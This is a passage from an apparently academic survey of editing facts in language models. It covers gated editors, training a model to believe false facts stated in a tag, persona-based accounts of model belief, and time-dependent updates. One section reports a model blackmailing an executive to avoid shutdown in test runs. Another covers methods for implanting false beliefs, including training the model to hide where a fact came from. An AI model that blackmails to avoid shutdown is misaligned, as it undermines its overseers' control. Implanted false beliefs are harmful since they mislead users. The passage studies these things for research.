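MEMOIR gives each prompt a fingerprint based on which of the layer's inputs are most active. The fingerprint determines which columns of a side memory store the edit, so edits rarely overwrite one another. For a new prompt, the system finds the edit with the most similar fingerprint, calculates the fraction R of active positions the two fingerprints share, and uses that edit only if R reaches a threshold τ. Without this step, the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

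*REPAIR* (2025) extends WISE to several side memories. It uses the memory with the highest score, or the original matrix if no score passes the threshold. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) returns to GRACE's codebook but scales every activation to length 1, so the gate depends only on direction. The gate opens if q·kᵢ > c, where q is the scaled activation, kᵢ is a stored key and c is a fixed threshold. Before this comparison, the system moves q one small step towards the stored keys it most resembles, which helps rewordings reach the right entry. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for edited prompts, rewordings and unrelated questions all stayed above 0.89 through 50,000 edits.

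One step is enough, and repeating it too many times to recognise rewordings would make the gate open for every prompt. Fang and colleagues prove that, in the standard version of this procedure, repeating the step indefinitely draws any prompt, even one unrelated to any edit, into the region spanned by the stored keys.

Published scores for these systems vary widely. Fang and colleagues also tested GRACE with 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8B and the same dataset, but reported a score of 0.02 for rewordings, compared with 0.37 in the table. The two groups presumably set up or scored the test differently. Both found that GRACE scored far below the newer systems.

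The near-perfect scores for unrelated questions are not very impressive, because almost any gate would stay closed for the unrelated questions in this dataset. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that these questions share neither words nor meaning with the edits.

### Similar words, different questions

Rizwan and colleagues looked at harder cases and found that activations often follow wording more closely than meaning. In one example, the edit concerns the prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" may be closer to it than the rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". If the Portsmouth prompt is at distance 2 and the rewording is at distance 3, any radius large enough to include the rewording also wrongly includes the Portsmouth prompt.

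For each edit in a sample, the researchers compared one rewording with one irrelevant prompt that shared many words with the edit. The irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the rewording was in 46 per cent of cases for T5-small, and in 10 or 11 per cent for GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B. These cases can't fully explain GRACE's failures, because on Llama-2-7B it recognised only 0.2 per cent of rewordings in a test that included irrelevant prompts of this kind. Rizwan and colleagues attribute most of this low rate to GRACE's very small radius, which also excluded the irrelevant prompts.

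They trained a small extra network to move rewordings closer to an edit and lookalikes further away. They then gave each edit its own radius:

εᵢ = (largest distance from the edit to any of its training rewordings) + τ

With 2,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, this gate applied the edit to 90.6 per cent of new rewordings and left 86.9 per cent of the lookalikes alone. Raising τ increases the first figure and lowers the second. If the edit corrects a drug dose, the model gives the old dose when the gate misses a rewording. When the gate lets a lookalike through, the model may give a patient the dose of another drug with a similar name. The second error is arguably worse, because the model may have answered the lookalike question correctly before the edit.

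An access table can describe such a gate, with one row for all prompts within a certain distance of a key. Researchers can calculate the distance before they see the answer and use it to predict which information the model will draw on, so the row counts as a context. But when GRACE's radii are small, each row covers little more than a single wording. A model with 1,000 edits then has close to 1,000 extra contexts, so context-relative consistency rules out hardly any conflicts between its answers.

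Similarity of wording is also a poor justification for a boundary. The two Pittsburgh prompts concern the same fact, so there is no good reason to answer one from new information and the other from old. Yalcin's defence of fragmentation divides beliefs by question, so it would put both in the same fragment and Portsmouth in another. A gate based on wording can separate the two Pittsburgh prompts and group one of them with Portsmouth.

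### Questions that need the edit and something else

Suppose SERAC stores the Messi edit and someone asks which league Messi's club plays in. If the gate stays closed, the original model answers with the French league. If the gate opens, the second model receives the fact that Messi plays for Inter Miami, but must supply the club's league from its own weights. In Mitchell and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the second model was T5-small and the original was the much larger T5-large, so the system passed such questions to the model with less stored knowledge.

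SERAC's high score on hard in-scope questions doesn't measure how often this works, because the test included questions such as where Boris Johnson is prime minister, which the edit alone answers. A chained question can also need two edits, like the one about the employer of WALL-E's creator. SERAC retrieves only the most relevant edit, which keeps edits from interfering with one another but also keeps the second model from combining them.

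An alternative is to put the retrieved edit in the original model's prompt. When Mitchell and colleagues tried this, the model correctly answered only 27.8 per cent of the in-scope questions in the hard test. Later models are better at using facts in a prompt, as LLaMA's results on RippleEdits show, so the same design would probably work better now. Guo and colleagues use a version of it that looks up stored facts at each step of a chained question.

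GRACE does worse on the question about the league, because training adjusts each stored value to produce one particular answer. If the question falls within the radius, the model will probably reply "Inter Miami". Calling this a fragment of belief would be misleading, because GRACE stores only a response behind its gate, with no other information for the model to combine with it.

It is more plausible that WISE creates one. Its side memory starts as a copy of the original matrix, and the rest of the network stays the same, so most of what the model knew should remain available behind the gate. However, WISE places the side memory in a fairly late layer, such as the 27th, and experiments with ROME by He and colleagues suggest that an edit so late often misses the first step of a two-step question. In the *MEMOIR* experiments, MEMOIR did better than WISE and the other editors on multi-step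 questions from RippleEdits.

Gates can prevent some contradictions within an answer. In SERAC, one model writes the whole reply, so the system should not mention the Eiffel Tower based on old information and then say it is in Rome, as Thibodeau's model did. But the gate checks only the prompt. If someone asks for an article about famous footballers and their homes, the classifier may find no relevant edit, and the original model would say that Messi lives in Paris.

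### Who decides where a gate opens

In SERAC, the people who label prompts for the classifier decide its scope. In most of the other systems, an engineer chooses a number, such as GRACE's starting radius, HoReN's threshold c or MEMOIR's τ. Rizwan and colleagues found their own τ by trying a range of values to see which balanced the scores best. The boundary of an edit then depends partly on which rewordings and unrelated questions a benchmark happens to include. (When *LadderEdit* (2026) compares its own editing method with GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR, it lets each of them use its own gate, on the grounds that the gate is part of the editor.)

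Using a single margin τ for all edits also means that an edit about a drug dose gets the same margin as one about a footballer's club. GRACE and Rizwan and colleagues' system store a radius for each edit, so developers could give a doubtful fact a smaller one. This would only partly meet Egan's case for confining doubtful beliefs, because the distance between activations measures how similar two prompts are, and a high-stakes question can closely resemble a harmless one. "What is the maximum dose?" may come from a student revising for an exam or from a nurse with a patient waiting.

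### A fact in a tag

A developer can choose where an edit applies by putting a tag in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any fact stated in the tag, because ordinary SDF requires a new training run for each set of facts. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to video games, and up to 500 documents for each fact. They put a tag stating the fact before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the tag.

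The aim is to add a pair (tag with p, W_p) to the model's state for any fact p the developer chooses, where W_p is the set of worlds the model treats as open when it reads the tag with p. Training on documents alone didn't keep these fragments separate. The model often acted on false facts even without a tag, with a leakage score of 0.56. The researchers therefore added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. They also had to keep the learning rate low, because higher rates made the model believe the facts without the tag.

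The tests used facts that Qwen3-8B had never seen in training. A response counted towards the belief rate only if the model acted on the fact without naming the tag or prompt as the source. This helps separate believing something from going along with it, as in Norby's example of the man with the gold tooth. The untrained model often went along with a tagged fact but nearly always mentioned where it came from.

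On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the untrained model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The same generator wrote the training and test facts, which may have made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000. Results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are less encouraging. It acted on about 90 per cent of the facts, but at most 20 per cent of the time without mentioning the prompt. Larger models may be better at detecting that a fact comes from the prompt.

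### Push-back and the internal reading

Models abandon tagged beliefs more easily than ordinary SDF beliefs when challenged. In one test, a user asked whether a false fact was accurate, then twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. The trained Qwen3-8B still asserted the fact at the end of 47 per cent of these conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the untrained model. The trained model was less likely to keep asserting facts that contradicted well-known truths or concerned events after its original training.

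Sutradhar and Roger also read the models' activations with the Jacobian lens, counting how many of its ten strongest words meant something like "false". In the model without tag training, the average count just after a tagged fact was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. In the model with tag training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. The trained model therefore showed almost no sign of treating false facts differently from true ones.

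This is good evidence against simple pretence, but training also lowered the count outside the tag. For a different set of false statements, placed in the system prompt without a tag, the count fell from 1.74 to about 0.3. Training had made the model less likely to register falsehoods in its instructions generally, so some of the drop inside the tag may be a side effect.

To stop the model from mentioning the tag, the researchers added reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards chosen behaviour. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the fact without naming its source and 0 otherwise. This is almost the same as their main measure of belief. The belief rate rose, and the model kept to the fact under push-back in 55 per cent of conversations, up from 47 per cent. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned only not to mention the tag.

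In one failed attempt with a higher learning rate, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing while its belief rate reached 1.0. The Jacobian lens is a better check because nobody trained the model to lower the lens's falsity reading. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to hold on to facts with a higher falsity reading, with a correlation of −0.37. Before reinforcement learning, there was almost no correlation, so a low reading did not predict how firmly the model would defend a fact.

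The tag has not yet proved useful for the tests of AI behaviour that motivated it. Sutradhar and Roger put the 27-billion-parameter model in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when they used a tag to tell it that the situation was real. They don't claim that the model believed the tag, since behaviour alone can't show belief.

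### Telling real things from invented ones

Ordinary SDF can damage beliefs that have nothing to do with the implanted fact. Nutter and colleagues found that it made models more willing to accept that invented things exist, which they call reality drift. They asked, for example, "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and began the model's answer with "It is". They then compared the probabilities of the next word:

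p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

Qwen3-14B assigned a 1 per cent probability to Harry Potter being real before SDF, and 55 per cent after SDF on documents that described an unusual habit, such as self-promotion. When Nutter and colleagues ran the same training on the base model and grafted the result onto Qwen3-14B, the probability was 25 per cent.

Weaker belief in the implanted facts doesn't explain why grafting does less damage than SDF. In an experiment with five false facts, the researchers compared a grafted model with an SDF model from earlier in its training that believed the facts about as strongly. The average gap in p(real) between real and made-up things was 87.3 percentage points before either edit, 80.5 after grafting and 60.3 after SDF.

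Sutradhar and Roger applied the same test to 24 real things, such as olivine, and 24 invented ones, such as "orrenite". The last column is the average p(real) for real things minus the average for invented ones.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on a single fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
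| Training with tags | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training with tags on about a thousand facts did less than a third as much damage as SDF on a single fact. The models became too ready to accept invented things, but they didn't start to doubt real ones.

The tag is probably part of the reason. Nutter and colleagues found that placing a marker before every SDF document reduced a model's average p(real) for made-up things from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, although it also weakened the intended behaviour. But the tagged model had also trained on the original model's answers to ordinary requests, which may have protected it too. The test prompts contained no tag, so these results don't show whether a false fact tied to the tag makes the model more credulous about other things when the tag is present.

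### Is a tagged fragment consistent?

Tagged models can combine the false fact with ordinary knowledge, the task on which the gates did worst. When a tag stated that Apple was founded in 1995, Qwen3-8B used 2023 as the current year and calculated that the company was 28 years old. When another tag stated that Python dated from 2015, the model supplied 2004 as the date for Facebook and gave the difference as 11 years.

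Other answers are less coherent. One tag described an invented effect that deepens the boundary between the Earth's crust and mantle. A tagged version of OLMo-2-7B wrote that the boundary beneath one region would deepen by about 1.2 kilometres per millennium, then predicted 1.2 kilometres over the next century, when that rate gives only 0.12. A small model might make the same mistake without a tag. Despite the mistake, the answer counted as a success, because the belief rate doesn't measure whether the rest of a response is consistent.

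A tagged false fact makes a model globally inconsistent by design, since the model believes something else when the tag is absent. To meet the context-relative standard, its outputs only need to be consistent while the tag is present, but contradictions like the one about the Earth's crust violate even that. Better tags may not solve the problem, because most of the separate, untagged SDF models that Sutradhar and Roger trained as teachers for a tagged model could not give an internally consistent account of a world in which their fact was true.

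## One model, many speakers: whose belief is edited?

A tag confines a fact to the prompts where a developer has put the tag. Ordinary prompts can also affect which facts a model uses, because they suggest who is speaking. Language models learn from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, so two contradictory answers from a model may reflect two different people's views. An edit could then change what the model says about a fact when it answers as one speaker, but not when it answers as others.

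### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author who wrote only what that author believed, and trained a small network to continue them. Nothing in an article identified its author's type.

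Of the articles that the trained network wrote, 31 per cent fitted a type A author, 33 per cent fitted type B, and the remaining 36 per cent fitted only type O. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89 per cent of the time. The network had no consistent view of its own, but it had learned to infer the author's type and continue the article as that type of author would.

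A type O author believes everything in the type A and type B sets combined. Lewis likewise defined the beliefs of a person with two fragments as the union of those fragments. But Lewis never used both of his own fragments at once, whereas a type O author can draw on both sets in a single article. If each article is a context and each set is consistent, the type A and type B articles meet the context-relative standard, but some type O articles may not.

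Andreas concludes that beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context", and that we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to believe anything. Larger models can keep several such agents apart in one text. GPT-3 continued a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, Pat predicted they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first and was wrong. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply a similar idea to chatbots, describing them as playing roles. This lets them use everyday words like "believe" without attributing human characteristics to the model.

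### Which speaker does an edit change?

Hase and colleagues point out that if a model simulates many agents, a weight edit doesn't specify whose beliefs it should change. The prompt "The Space Needle is in" could come from anyone. They suggest this may be one reason edits fail to carry over to other prompts, since a different prompt may lead the model to simulate a different speaker.

The problem is easier to see if we write the probability of an answer as an average over possible speakers:

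P(answer | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(answer | s, prompt)

Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker. Up-to-date speakers name Inter Miami as Messi's club with probability 0.9, and out-of-date speakers do so with probability 0.1. If a neutral prompt is equally likely to come from either kind, the model says "Inter Miami" with probability 0.5. An edit could raise this to 0.8 by raising the probability the model gives to an up-to-date speaker from 0.5 to 0.875 (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1). It could also do so by raising the probability that out-of-date speakers name Inter Miami from 0.1 to 0.7 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7).

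| Probability of the up-to-date answer | Before the edit | Edit changes who is likely to be speaking | Edit changes what out-of-date speakers say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt about Messi's club | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prompt about Messi's club, clearly from an out-of-date speaker | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Neutral prompt about another fact on which they differ in the same way | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

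A test with neutral prompts about Messi can't distinguish these two edits. The first edit leaves the out-of-date speakers' belief about Messi unchanged and alters the model's answers to questions unrelated to him.

However, most people use models that were trained further after learning to continue text. Hase and colleagues note that training on human ratings rewards truthful, consistent answers, which may give a model beliefs of its own. Nobody knows to what extent it does. So when an edit fails to spread, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may still be imitating the many people who wrote its training text.

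### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting a model's answers from one inferred degree of belief is the best evidence that capable models have a single view of a question. If z is the degree of belief, say that a patient has kidney disease, then the model's stated probabilities should average z, and the chance that it says yes to a decision should rise with z:

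log [P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α + β log [z / (1 − z)], with β > 0

The constants α and β can differ between questions but are the same across cases, so the researchers can estimate them from one set of cases and use them on new ones.

Three of the 16 questions ask how likely something is, and the other 13 ask for decisions. Twelve of the decisions come in matched groups of three. In one group, the researchers first tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent, then tell it that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, and then offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three if z is above 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, and no if it is below.

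For capable models, the predictions stayed accurate on wordings and subject areas that the researchers had not used to estimate the constants. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90 per cent as useful for prediction as all the other answers together. When the decision was worded as a bet, weaker models often said yes only at a higher probability.

These results are evidence against the model having a separate fragment for each type of question, but not against Andreas's view, because the questions changed while the speaker stayed the same. Even in the werewolf game, the model was given what one player knew but answered as an analyst rather than as that player. If a model simulates speakers and the same helpful assistant answers all 16 questions, we should expect one degree of belief. A better test would have the model answer the 16 questions as each of two different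 speakers and check whether one value of z still predicted all 32 answers. For an edited model, the questions would also have to be about the edited fact rather than details supplied in the prompt.

Smolin and Wilder compared separate runs of the same model. They had two models write five different lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which line of reasoning the model had written. Answers given after one line of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another, though usually less well than answers from the same line did. Runs of the same model therefore start from similar beliefs and diverge as they reason.

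### Beliefs that change during a conversation

Longer conversations can move them much further. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two opposing statements, gave them something to do, and then asked again. They also tested behaviour with tasks where the choice of action implied a view. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply a view about eating animals. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed.

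| Activity between the two tests | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated | Claude 4 Sonnet, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion by another model | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading about a topic | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Researching a topic | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate and almost none after research. But the activities are not directly comparable, because the debates and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and possibly unsafe requests, while the reading and research concerned politics. People also change their minds about morality and politics, and changing your mind after hearing an argument is not inconsistent. The results are weaker evidence about factual beliefs, such as which club a footballer plays for. Still,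 every new conversation starts from the same parameters, so two users who argued in opposite directions could leave one model with opposite views at once.

A newer study looked inside a model while its answers changed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish true from false answers using the activations of Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. They included examples where a user had told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth, so that the classifier would not merely detect the answer the user expected. If φ is the classifier's score for an answer, their measure for a set of questions is

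margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

A negative margin means that the model represents the false answers as truer than the true ones. The margin stayed positive throughout the conversations for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. In one scripted conversation, the model's lines described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually included a claim to be a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about this topic fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. It made little difference that other models had written the script.

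In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The copies shared a conversation and a set of parameters, so neither of these can explain the swings. Stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing roles and that its knowledge hasn't fundamentally changed. They tested only a few conversations, but the results suggest that speakers share most general facts and differ on the subjects that define their roles. It would be easy to check whether speakers also share an edited fact by including it among the general questions.

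### Thin roles and deep characters

A model can play a role without adopting the role's beliefs. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on answers in the voice of a historical figure, it often withdrew the figure's outdated claims when challenged, while staying in character. It defended claims accepted both in the figure's time and today 64.9 per cent of the time, far more often than outdated ones. Modern knowledge therefore still determined which claims the model would defend.

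Sturgeon and colleagues' probes barely moved, which seems to conflict with the swings that Lampinen and colleagues found. The reason probably isn't where each team took its readings. Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from the model's own answers, and Sturgeon and colleagues from statements in the user's turn, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements to the model's turn. The subject may matter more. A model that plays Darwin has plenty of evidence about evolution in its training, but much less to settle whether it is conscious. This difference in evidence wouldn't explain the result for chakras, though.

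Training that causes emergent misalignment has deeper effects. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model trained this way defended false claims 56 per cent of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time. False statements that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true on the probe's scale, more than five times as far as the historical figures' outdated beliefs.

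Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review evidence that such training works largely by moving a model towards a malicious character it could already play. This resembles the edit in the earlier table that changes who is likely to be speaking. Training a model on a single false fact could cause a smaller change of the same kind, which developers would miss if they tested only that fact and its consequences.

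### Who the believer could be

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, has the beliefs we attribute to a chatbot. One candidate is the model itself, defined by its weights (its parameters). Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a neural network's weights would encode its inactive beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. This makes the weights a natural thing to edit, but they may not be what holds the beliefs. A person's brain stores memories, but we say that the person remembers, not the brain tissue. Hofweber and colleagues' argument about truthfulness better supports treating the model as the believer, because the training they describe applies to the model as a whole.

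In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about internal representations are mainly about the language model, while questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot built from it. Belief here means a disposition to answer and act, so their distinction favours treating the chatbot as the believer. But "the chatbot" could mean a single conversation or a character that appears in many conversations.

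Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity that lasts as long as the conversation, even if the company moves it to different hardware or a different model. Beckmann and Butlin agree that a conversation is a better candidate for what we talk to than the weights alone, but they think a change of model brings in a new mind, because a model passes far more than text from one word to the next. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 separate signals from the previous 100. A different model would have to build its own signals from the text alone.

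Suppose a company switches a long conversation from a model with the Messi edit to an unedited one, and the answer about Messi's club changes from Inter Miami to Paris Saint-Germain. According to Chalmers, the same believer has changed its answer, while Beckmann and Butlin hold that a second believer has replaced the first.

The remaining candidate is the character or persona. Andreas attributes beliefs to the agents a model simulates. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the possibility that characters have minds. They reply to Jonathan Birch, who thinks characters exist only in the user's imagination, partly because several models may produce one character's words.

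Beckmann and Butlin count only stable characters that a model tends to return to, such as the helpful assistant. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine" and altered its stored activations from earlier turns, without changing the text or the parameters. The model gave that description ten times out of ten before the change and called itself a language model ten times out of ten afterwards. An intervention can therefore change the speaker without changing any fact stored in the parameters.

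The helpful assistant may also differ from the other characters a model writes. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes an online debate in which Chalmers says that Claude "realizes" the assistant and doesn't merely play it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, suggests that if the model is playing John F. Kennedy when it writes his lines in a transcript, it may be playing the assistant too. Anthropic's account treats personas as something models learn from predicting text, and cites Andreas for the idea.

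### One fragmented believer or two consistent ones

Suppose a company runs two chatbots, Ada and Bruno, on the model with the Messi edit. Ada hosts a football quiz and says that Messi plays for Inter Miami, while Bruno plans trips and tells fans to go to Paris to see him. Each chatbot is consistent on its own, and the number of believers depends on which candidate we choose as the believer.

| The believer is | Ada and Bruno in separate conversations | Ada and Bruno in one conversation |
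|---|---|---|
| The weights | One fragmented believer | One fragmented believer |
| A conversation | Two consistent believers | One fragmented believer |
| A character, however thin | Two consistent believers | Two consistent believers |
| A stable persona that spans conversations | One fragmented believer | One fragmented believer |

The last row depends on Ada and Bruno being the same helpful assistant under two names. They would count as two believers only if their characters differed as deeply as those of the assistant and the malicious character.

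Whether an agent is globally consistent depends on which contexts belong to it. If Ada and Bruno are two agents, each is globally consistent and they disagree with each other. If every context had its own believer, the two standards would be equivalent, and no conflict between contexts could violate either. This is the triviality objection again, with believers in place of contexts, and the reply is similar: researchers should decide what counts as a believer before they see the answers, and for reasons unrelated to the edit they hope to defend. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can coherently be identified with an instance, a model or a persona, which makes it more important to choose in advance.

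Beckmann and Butlin consider a persona that spans conversations and has contradictory beliefs because two users have told it different stories. They don't find this very troubling, since people believe different things at different times and different experiences explain the difference. That defence doesn't work for Ada and Bruno. Nobody told Bruno that Messi plays in Paris, and both chatbots run on the same edited weights. They differ because the edit affected only one of them.

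Counting two believers also does little to help users. If Ada gave doctors the corrected drug dose and Bruno wrote the old one into hospital software, patients would be in just as much danger whether we called this one fragmented believer or two consistent ones. The company built both chatbots and is responsible for their combined effects, so it should want the correction to reach every character that gives medical advice, whether or not it also reaches characters in a novel.

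The number of believers affects how developers should look for the fault. If speakers have separate beliefs, developers should not only reword questions about the edited fact but also put them to each character they plan to release. They should also ask about unrelated matters on which the characters disagreed before the edit. If those answers have changed too, the edit has probably changed who is speaking.

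## A new prime minister: when should an edit apply?

Developers who know whose beliefs they want to edit still have to decide which of that believer's answers should change. In an invented example, Berg was prime minister of Norland from 2019 until June 2026, when Dahl took over. A model still names Berg, so its developers edit it to replace Berg with Dahl as the current prime minister.

After the edit, the model answers "Dahl" when someone asks directly who the prime minister is. The table shows which answers to eight prompts each standard would then accept. Suppose the model knows that Berg and Dahl come from different towns, and that Ida, in the seventh prompt, has been on a polar expedition without news since May 2026.

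| Prompt | Global consistency | Context-relative consistency | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of Norland? | Dahl | Dahl | This is the belief that the edit put in place |
| Who heads Norland's government? | Dahl | Dahl | The question is the same, and simple rewordings normally share a context |
| The first question, in Urdu | Dahl | Dahl or Berg | The question is the same, but a language can be a context |
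| Which town does Norland's prime minister come from? | Dahl's town | Either town | The question concerns the same office today, but two-step questions may have their own fragment |
| Who was prime minister of Norland in 2022? | Berg | Berg | The question is about another time |
| In a realistic novel set in Norland in 2022, who is prime minister? | Berg | Berg | The question is about a story with a 2022 background |
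| Who does Ida think is prime minister of Norland? | Berg | Berg | The question is about Ida's beliefs, and she has missed the news |
| Check this claim: Dahl is prime minister of Norland. | True | True or false | The question is the same, but checking a claim can be a context |

These verdicts take the model's other beliefs as given, including that Berg governed in 2022. They cover only definite answers, since "I don't know" would violate neither standard. If the novelist has invented a different prime minister, the model should follow the novel.

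### A changed question or a changed belief

Three of the eight prompts should still get the answer "Berg", but the model doesn't need fragments to give it. The date, the novel and Ida change what the prompt asks without changing what the model believes about Norland. There is a single possible world in which Berg governed in 2022, Dahl governs now and Ida hasn't heard about the change. All the answers in the global consistency column are true in that world, so a model with one undivided body of belief could give them all.

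*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats facts about office-holders as functions of time. For Norland, the function is

PM(t) = Berg if t is from 2019 to June 2026, and Dahl if t is later

A prompt supplies the time t, and the model looks up who was prime minister at t. A model that answers "Berg" for 2022 and "Dahl" for today is applying the same function to two different times.

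The two answers seem to conflict only because researchers usually write facts as triples. A triple has no place for a date, so (Norland, prime minister, Berg) and (Norland, prime minister, Dahl) can't both be true of a country with one prime minister at a time. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) removes the conflict by adding a start and end date to each triple.

The two standards therefore differ only when the model gives different answers to the same question about the actual present, as it may with the Urdu prompt, the question about the town and the request to check the claim. To check whether two prompts contain the same question, one can write each question out in full, including its date, the story it concerns (if any) and the person whose beliefs it is about.

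Users often leave out the date, so the model has to assume one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites a study of four unedited models that could recall both an earlier and a later holder of the same position. The models favoured the earlier holder in 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of cases. Adding a line with a date before the question switched them to the later holder in 61 to 81 per cent of those cases. A model that answers "Berg" when the question is undated but "Dahl" when the prompt gives today's date has probably assumed the wrong date. The cases that adding a date did not fix are more likely to be real conflicts.

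*ViAdminShift* also cites evidence that models often choose the current answer in a multiple-choice test but give an outdated one when they write freely. Unless the options hint at a date, the question is the same in both formats, so a globally consistent model would give the same answer.

A model can also be consistent but out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a version of Llama 2 whose training data ended in September 2022 named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor when the data ended, but by 2024 the governor was Shapiro. Making the model's beliefs agree with one another would not have supplied the new information it needed.

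### Updates and corrections

Yin and colleagues distinguish updating a fact that has changed from correcting one that was wrong all along. Suppose Berg had never been prime minister, and the model had learned the name from an encyclopedia that confused Norland with its neighbour. The edit would still replace the same triple with the same new one, but the answer for 2022 should change too. The answer about Ida would depend on whether she had read that encyclopedia.

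The triple alone doesn't show which kind of edit it is. This is a practical example of the missing context that Hase and colleagues complain about. Developers could supply that context by adding a date or a reason. In the Norland edit, the words "now" and "no longer" provide it.

### A logic in which statements hold in contexts

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wanted programs to reason about contexts directly. In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, he writes ist(c, p) to mean that proposition p is true in context c. For example, Holmes is a detective who never married in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, but a Supreme Court justice who married once in the context of American legal history. These statements don't conflict because the name refers to a different person in each context. McCarthy and Buvac (1997) mention in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)* that contexts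 commonly differ in time, place and terminology.

A statement moves from one context to another only if a rule carries it there, which McCarthy calls lifting. His rule for time is

ist(specialize-time(t, c), p) ≡ ist(c, at-time(t, p))

Here specialize-time(t, c) is a version of context c fixed at time t. Under the rule, p is true in that version exactly when "p at time t" is true in c. In a context fixed at 2022, a program can state that Berg is prime minister without giving a date. When it lifts the statement into a wider context, it has to add the date. The wider context can then contain both "Berg is prime minister in 2022" and "Dahl is prime minister today" without contradiction.

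Lifting gives a more formal test of whether the question or the belief has changed. To lift two answers, we restate them in a shared context and add the assumptions behind each. If the restated answers are compatible, the question changed. The assumptions behind the Urdu answer don't include a different date, so lifting it gives "Berg is prime minister today", which still conflicts with the English answer.

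A program can also enter a context, reason there and leave with its conclusion. For example, it could enter the 2022 context, work out that the prime minister comes from Berg's town, and leave with the conclusion that this was true in 2022. McCarthy also suggests keeping the reasons for a belief in the outer context. When he wrote the paper, he believed that George Bush was president partly because that day's news had called him that. A program could reason from the belief alone in an inner context and still have the reasons available if someone challenged the belief.

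### Why Cyc gave up one consistent world

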